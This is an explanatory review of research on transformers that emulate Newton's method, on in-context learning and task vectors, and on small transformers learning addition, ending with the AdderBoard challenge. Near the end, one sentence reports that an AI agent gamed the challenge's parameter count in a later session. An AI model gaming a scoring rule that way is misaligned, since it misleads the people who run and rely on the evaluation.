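Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, handled the inversion with an old procedure that uses only multiplication and subtraction. To invert a matrix *A*, it starts from a rough guess *X* and repeatedly replaces it with *X*(2*I* − *AX*), where *I* is the identity matrix. The procedure also works for ordinary numbers. If the guess for 1/4 is 0.1, the first step gives 0.1 × (2 − 4 × 0.1) = 0.16, and the next three give about 0.218, 0.246 and 0.2499. Each step squares the relative error, which falls from 60% to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and 0.03%.

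One step of this procedure takes two attention layers, while the 2023 construction needed 13. For linear regression, *T* steps take *T* + 3 layers.

The main theorem concerns logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label. It shows that a transformer can approximately carry out each step of Newton's method. The number of steps grows very slowly, as log log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the final error. The bound on the transformer's width grows much faster, as 1/*ε*⁸, so halving the error would multiply that bound by 256.

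The theorem assumes linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that real transformers use to turn attention scores into proportions. It also assumes that each example's input vector has length at most 1, that the loss includes a penalty on large weights, and that the error at each step is small enough to begin with. The transformer is again constructed by hand.

Giannou and colleagues also trained models, which did not follow the construction closely. On linear regression, the models' predictions fell between those of Newton's procedure and a faster variant, but adding layers beyond the fourth barely helped, which the researchers attribute to the training method. Outside the range of the training data, the models didn't reproduce the underlying straight line. On a small logistic regression task, trained transformers approached Newton's solution with far fewer layers than the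 construction uses. The trained models therefore seem to use a different, more compact method, at least on inputs like those in training.

### What language models do with long and mixed prompts

Xiong's two papers are about full-sized language models. These models commonly overlook information in the middle of a long prompt. In the first paper, *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this by fine-tuning models on made-up lookup exercises. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 350 prompts. Each contained 85 lists of number pairs, about 3,900 tokens in total, and the model had to find the number paired with a particular key. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already do this almost perfectly, so they trained it on 150 harder prompts in which each key was a group of numbers that partly overlapped with other keys.

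The skill carried over to ordinary text. In the main test, a model had to answer a question using 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. When that document was tenth, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by 10.5%. The number exercises helped more than fine-tuning on examples of the test task.

Training on the number pairs also did little damage to Mistral's other abilities, changing its scores on five general benchmarks by about half a percentage point at most. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, three other long-prompt training sets lowered its score by 2.2 to 6.3 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on unfamiliar facts encourages a model to invent things, and number pairs contain no facts. The main limit, a serious one for practical use, is that the gains disappeared when the other 19 documents were related to the question, as they would be if a search engine had picked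 them.

The second paper, *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, is about prompts that mix several tasks. The researchers gave models examples of addition with the answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, 20 of each in random order, followed by a new sum. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. In one case, Llama-3 70B gave one of the four correct answers a probability of 52% and the other three between 11% and 22% each. GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B behaved similarly, and in all four sets of tasks every model gave noticeable probability to the answers of at least two tasks.

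These models may have seen mixed prompts in their training data, so Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on eight tasks, each to copy the character at a particular position. Every training prompt contained only one task. When they tested the model on prompts with half the examples from one task and half from another, it gave each of the two answers a probability of about 50%. They also proved that a seven-layer transformer can have weights that do this for any number of tasks, provided each layer has one attention head per task.

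Larger models were generally better at handling several tasks at once. Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on prompts that mixed examples of six tasks. The larger models usually ranked more of the six correct answers among their top six, and their probabilities more closely matched the proportion of examples from each task.

However, the model performs several tasks at once only when it produces the first token. After that, the rest of the answer usually follows a single task. One interpretation is that the model is uncertain which task the prompt calls for, so it spreads probability across several. Xiong and colleagues offer a similar picture, in which the model weights each task's answer by the probability that the prompt calls for that task. Even under this interpretation, the model has to compute several answers in the same pass.

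### Moving the work into internal states

A model that picks up a task from examples must store some description of the task internally. Earlier researchers had found that a single list of numbers inside a language model, called a task vector, can hold much of this description. When they copied the vector from a run with examples into a run without any, the model still did the task. Xiong and colleagues used the same technique on prompts that mixed examples of different tasks, and found that the vector for a mixture lay between the vectors for the separate tasks. Inserting a weighted average of two vectors made Llama-3 8B favour both answers, but it also led to more irrelevant output than a mixed prompt did, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

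In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Yang, Ziqian Lin, Kangwook Lee, Papailiopoulos and Nowak studied how task vectors form. They trained small transformers from scratch so they could control the data. On linear functions, a task vector alone gave predictions far better than chance but worse than those from real examples. The vectors were often weak and mixed with information about the particular question.

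To fix this, they added an extra term to the training loss, which also required the model to solve the task using only the vector from a place chosen in advance. This made the vector stronger, removed the need to search for it afterwards, and made the models more robust on data unlike the training data.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a follow-up from outside the group, conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. A task vector would then be closer to a blended example than to an abstract description of the task.

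Yang's dissertation applies the same idea to reasoning. With chain of thought, a model writes out every intermediate step, and harder problems need longer texts, which take more time and memory. Feeding the model's internal state directly back in as the next input, called a soft token, uses less of both than turning it into a word first. Soft tokens are hard to train because there are no correct ones to compare them with, and earlier attempts lost accuracy.

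Stoic-Reasoner, the joint work that forms the last study in Yang's dissertation, gets around this by having the model switch between producing soft tokens and writing out reasoning steps in ordinary words. The training loss compares the written steps with the correct ones. The model can only get the words right if the soft tokens before them contain the necessary information, so the loss trains the soft tokens indirectly. On small mathematical and logical benchmarks, this method matched or beat fine-tuning on full chains of thought and used much less computation to answer. The dissertation acknowledges that written steps are useful for understanding what a model is doing, so replacing them has a drawback.

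Soft tokens and loops are closely related. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) treats chain of thought as a kind of loop in which each pass through the model adds one token. A looped transformer can instead update many internal "thoughts" in parallel, and the paper proves that it can in theory reproduce chain of thought. Stoic-Reasoner is closer to chain of thought because it still adds soft tokens to a growing sequence. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) moves closer to loops by refining a fixed number of internal slots together.

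Research on looped models has moved well beyond regression. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of how looped transformers follow chains of links, cites both of the group's looped transformer papers and recent work on how looped language models improve with size. The group's own evidence comes from a much smaller scale. Its trained loops solved synthetic regression problems and some small tabular data sets, and Stoic-Reasoner has results only on small benchmarks.

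## Teaching small transformers arithmetic and extending it to longer numbers

The looped transformer of 2023 could run programs, but its designers had set the weights by hand. That year, the group also began to study whether a small transformer would learn an algorithm through ordinary training, and chose addition as the main test. A program can generate endless sums with known answers, so researchers can change the data, the format or the model one at a time and see the effect. This is hard to do with a large language model trained on internet text.

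Most of the models in this work had about 14 million parameters or fewer and started from random weights. Their results don't measure what the strongest language models of 2026 can do with numbers.

### Writing the answer backwards

To add 128 and 367 on paper, people start on the right. They add 8 + 7 = 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 and 1 + 3 = 4, so the answer is 495.

A language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit of a sum before it has written anything about the carries. Any digit of the problem can affect that first digit. For example, 128 + 371 is 499, but 128 + 372 is 500. If the model writes the answer in reverse, with 499 as 994, each step needs only the two digits in the current column and one carry.

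*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024, tested how much this matters. Nayoung Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues trained NanoGPT, a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters, to add numbers of up to three digits. Random sampling would almost never pick two one-digit numbers, so they balanced the data. A set of 10,000 examples contained all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with roughly equal numbers needing zero, one, two or three carries.

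They compared four formats. Two of them included a scratchpad, a form of chain of thought.

| Format | What the model writes for 128 + 367 | Tokens per example, including the problem | Examples needed for 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | 13 | Not reached; just over 85% with 10,000 |
| Reversed | 594 | 15 | More than 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | The digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 64 | 2,000 |
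| Detailed scratchpad | The full working for each column, then 495 | 281 | 1,000 |

The detailed scratchpad needs the fewest examples but the most text, about 281,000 tokens compared with 128,000 for the simplified scratchpad and somewhat over 60,000 for reversed answers. It also makes the trained model slower, because each answer takes 258 tokens instead of six.

The reversed format seems to teach the column-by-column method. In one test, the researchers gave a trained model a problem and two random wrong digits as the start of its answer, then checked the next digit it wrote. With the reversed format, that digit was never off by more than one, the error that a missing or extra carry would cause. With the plain format, it was that close only 61.55% of the time.

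Scratchpads work best when each step is easy. For subtraction, the model did much worse if it first had to decide which number was larger than if it subtracted column by column and corrected the sign at the end. For square roots, the steps involved division, and the scratchpad helped little. When Lee and colleagues randomized the digits and carries in the simplified scratchpad but kept the correct answers, the model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, apparently because it had learned to ignore the intermediate steps.

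A model that has already learned ordinary arithmetic from text can do worse with an unfamiliar format. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the largest GPT-3 model tested scored 80.9% on addition with reversed answers and 34% with plain ones, but on subtraction it did worse with reversed answers, scoring 66% compared with 84.8%. With the detailed scratchpad, it scored 99.5% on both.

### Why accuracy jumps

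With reversed answers, the model went abruptly from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly as the training set grew from about 1,000 to 4,000 examples. Lee and colleagues compared this jump to filling in a table with missing entries.

A table with 100 rows and 100 columns in which each entry is the sum of its row number and column number has rank 2, because every row is a combination of the same two rows, one made of 1s and one that counts upwards. A few known entries therefore determine many others. If 3 + 5 = 8, 3 + 9 = 12 and 7 + 5 = 12, then 7 + 9 must be 12 + 12 − 8 = 16. Algorithms for completing low-rank matrices use a more general version of this rule. Each entry they fill in helps them find more, so they tend to complete the whole table if they start with more than a certain number of known entries and get stuck if they start with fewer. For two-digit addition, one such algorithm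 and NanoGPT both made this transition at about 1,500 examples.

The comparison makes the jump less surprising, but it doesn't explain how the transformer adds. If a number appears in no example, its row and column are empty, and the algorithm cannot fill them. But when the researchers left 500 numbers out of the training data, NanoGPT trained on the reversed format still solved every test problem that contained them. The comparison also can't explain why the reversed format beats the plain one, since the table is the same whether the model writes 495 or 594.

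Leaving out a digit did more harm. A reversed-format model trained without any 5s in the units column solved only 66% of problems with a 5 there, although its training data had plenty of 5s in the other columns. The model had not fully learned to treat digits the same way in every column.

### Failure on longer numbers

The models also failed at length generalization, which means solving problems longer than any seen in training. One trained on one-digit and three-digit numbers could not add two-digit or four-digit numbers. Another, trained on plain sums of up to seven digits, failed on eight-digit sums.

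Scratchpads did not enable the models to add numbers longer than those in their training data. Given 8465 + 3541, a model trained on three-digit scratchpads dropped a digit from each number and added 846 and 351. Even when the researchers supplied all the intermediate steps, which led to 12006, it wrote 1206. Lee and colleagues concluded that the models had learned arithmetic "not as a flexible algorithm" but as a mapping that works for the lengths in their training data. The models did more than memorize, because they solved sums they had never seen, but they did not learn the method children learn at school.

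### Training on the model's own answers

Two years later, Nayoung Lee, Ziyang Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a 14-million-parameter transformer to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, although they gave it correct answers only for numbers of up to 16 digits. The method works in rounds:

1. Train the model on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits, with the problems and answers both reversed.
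2. Give it 50,000 new problems with 17 digits and record its answers, right or wrong.
3. Train it further on all the data so far, drawing half the examples from the newest batch.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

This works only if the model can already solve problems slightly longer than those it was trained on, which the 2023 models could not do. The new model was trained on far more data, with the problems reversed as well as the answers. It also had no positional encoding, which transformers usually use to represent each token's position. Any of these changes may explain the improvement.

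On harder tasks, the researchers had to filter the model's answers. When the model started at 10 digits and wrote sums in the ordinary order, its accuracy collapsed within ten rounds. Its wrong answers were often too short, so the researchers discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

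For multiplication, they began with five-digit numbers and had the model write out intermediate steps. Without filtering, it got only 13.7% of six-by-six-digit problems right after seven rounds. They then trained five models from different random starting weights and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On five-by-six-digit problems, the individual models were right 31% of the time on average, and the answers kept by the vote were right 93.3% of the time. Combined with the length filter, voting gave near-perfect results up to nine by nine digits after 31 rounds, but it required training five models instead of one.

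A faster schedule, which added several problem sizes per round, reached ten-by-ten-digit problems in 19 rounds instead of 41. For addition, the researchers chose the faster schedule by checking the model against correct answers, which would not be available for problems nobody has solved.

A model trained on its own answers is also trained on its mistakes, which can build up from round to round. Lee and colleagues call this an "error avalanche", and it happened in some of the paper's experiments, including the collapse in ordinary-order addition. Reversed addition, however, stayed near 100% accuracy without any filter. Losing 1% of its accuracy in each of the 84 rounds from 16 to 100 digits would have left the model at about 43%.

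To test how much error the model could tolerate, the researchers planted wrong answers in the data for reversed addition at round 5 or round 20, then trained for five more rounds. Accuracy remained stable until wrong answers reached a certain share of the data, then fell sharply. The model tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5. Realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit or a digit that was off by one, did more damage than random numbers. With further training, the model became more likely to repeat old mistakes on the same problems, but it could still go on to solve longer ones.

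Filtering therefore resolves the objection only when it can detect the mistakes. A length filter misses wrong answers of the right length, and a vote misses mistakes that most of the models share. Such mistakes were rare enough in these experiments for filtering to work. On a maze-solving task, voting did about as well as a program that checked every path.

### Telling the model which digits belong together

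A transformer normally numbers its tokens in order, so in 128 + 367 the 8 and the 7 get different position numbers even though they belong to the same column. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Korean university KAIST and Google Research, instead gives all the digits in a column the same position number.

They also reversed the answer and padded it with a zero, so the example becomes 128 + 367 = 5940. The hundreds digits 1, 3 and 4 might all get position 6, the tens digits 2, 6 and 9 position 7, the units digits 8, 7 and 5 position 8, and the extra zero position 5. During training the starting number is random, so the model also learns to use the position numbers that longer problems will need.

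A one-layer transformer trained this way on numbers of up to 30 digits added 200-digit numbers with more than 95% accuracy, without further rounds of training. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit numbers, and training on up to 20 was enough for 135-digit numbers. Cho and colleagues also proved by construction that a one-layer transformer can add numbers with more than eight million digits if it represents each token with 64 numbers.

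Starting from 10 digits, position coupling and self-improvement both reached about 70, but the comparison is rough because the self-improvement models had to write answers in the ordinary order, which is harder. A bigger difference is that position coupling requires the researcher to know which tokens belong together and build this into the model's input. Cho and colleagues leave tasks with unknown structure, such as most uses of ordinary language, to later work.

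Self-improvement doesn't change the model's design or require information about digit columns. It does need problems that get harder in small steps, and often a way to identify which answers to discard. Addition problems are easy to order this way because their difficulty is the number of digits. The Madison paper describes how to define difficulty for natural language or advanced mathematics as an open question.

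### Borrowing length from a related task

A third approach is to train on longer examples of related tasks. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits and on two related tasks with up to 32. One task was to add each column without carrying, which turns 128 + 367 into 485. The other was to mark where the carries go, in this case the tens column. In the best runs, the models could add numbers well beyond 16 digits, often as long as those in the related tasks.

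Together, those two tasks cover nearly everything that addition requires, so this result alone might not mean much. But long subtraction problems also helped, and training on multiplication by 3 with numbers of up to 16 digits extended addition beyond the eight digits it was trained on. Seeing longer inputs was not enough by itself, since addition didn't improve beyond its training length when the long task was to copy the first number of a sum.

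The effect is unreliable. With identical data, some random starting weights led to success and others didn't, and accuracy on 17 to 32 digits fluctuated during training. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, which neither task's training data had covered. Transfer worked best when neither task's training length was more than twice the other's.

Cai and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause of the transfer. They disabled attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, one at a time and measured how much performance on each task dropped. When transfer worked well, addition and the related task tended to depend on the same heads. This is a correlation, and they offer no theory that predicts when transfer will occur.

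Training on ordinary text can serve as the related task. The researchers fine-tuned saved versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different stages of its training on text and code. After fine-tuning, later versions handled longer sums and mazes better, although they could do almost no reversed addition beforehand.

### The smallest transformer that can add

In 2026 Papailiopoulos kept the numbers at ten digits and tried to shrink the model instead. Using the same prompt, he asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that would add such numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. He then opened the problem to everyone as a challenge called AdderBoard.

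An entry must contain at least one attention layer and write its answer one token at a time. The surrounding code must be generic enough to work for another task with different weights. The test consists of 10,000 random pairs of numbers plus ten special cases, including the longest possible chains of carries. Parameters that a model uses in several places count once, and fixed positional encodings don't count.

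By April 2026, the smallest trained model on the leaderboard had 62 parameters, and the smallest with hand-set weights had 10. Both scored 100%. The trained model came from a participant with the username tbukic, who used Claude Code, and the hand-set one came from lokimorty. In October, *Infinity Machine* (2026) described an AI agent that designed a five-parameter model in eight minutes for $1.05. The model passed all 10,010 tests. The agent gamed the parameter count in its next session.

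The gap between 62 and 10 parameters is only a rough measure of how much harder it is to find an adder by training than to write one down, because the counts leave out much of what people and agents build into the design. For example, the five-parameter model uses a fixed positional pattern that repeats every 11 tokens. That is presumably the distance between matching digits when a plus sign separates two ten-digit numbers, in which case the model wouldn't work on longer ones. The counts also depend on the choice of a transformer. Ziming Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimated that a recurrent network, which passes a small memory from one step to the next, could probably add ten-digit numbers with fewer than 10 parameters.

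The 99% threshold is also lenient. Only about 0.3% of random ten-digit problems have a carry that runs through three or more consecutive columns whose digits add up to nine, so a model could fail all of these and still pass. Most entries, however, scored 100%.

*Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, November 2026) describes AI agents that write small modules, including a calculator, directly as weights and attach them to a language model whose own weights stay fixed. With a set of these modules, a 0.6-billion-parameter model improved from 41% to 55% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.
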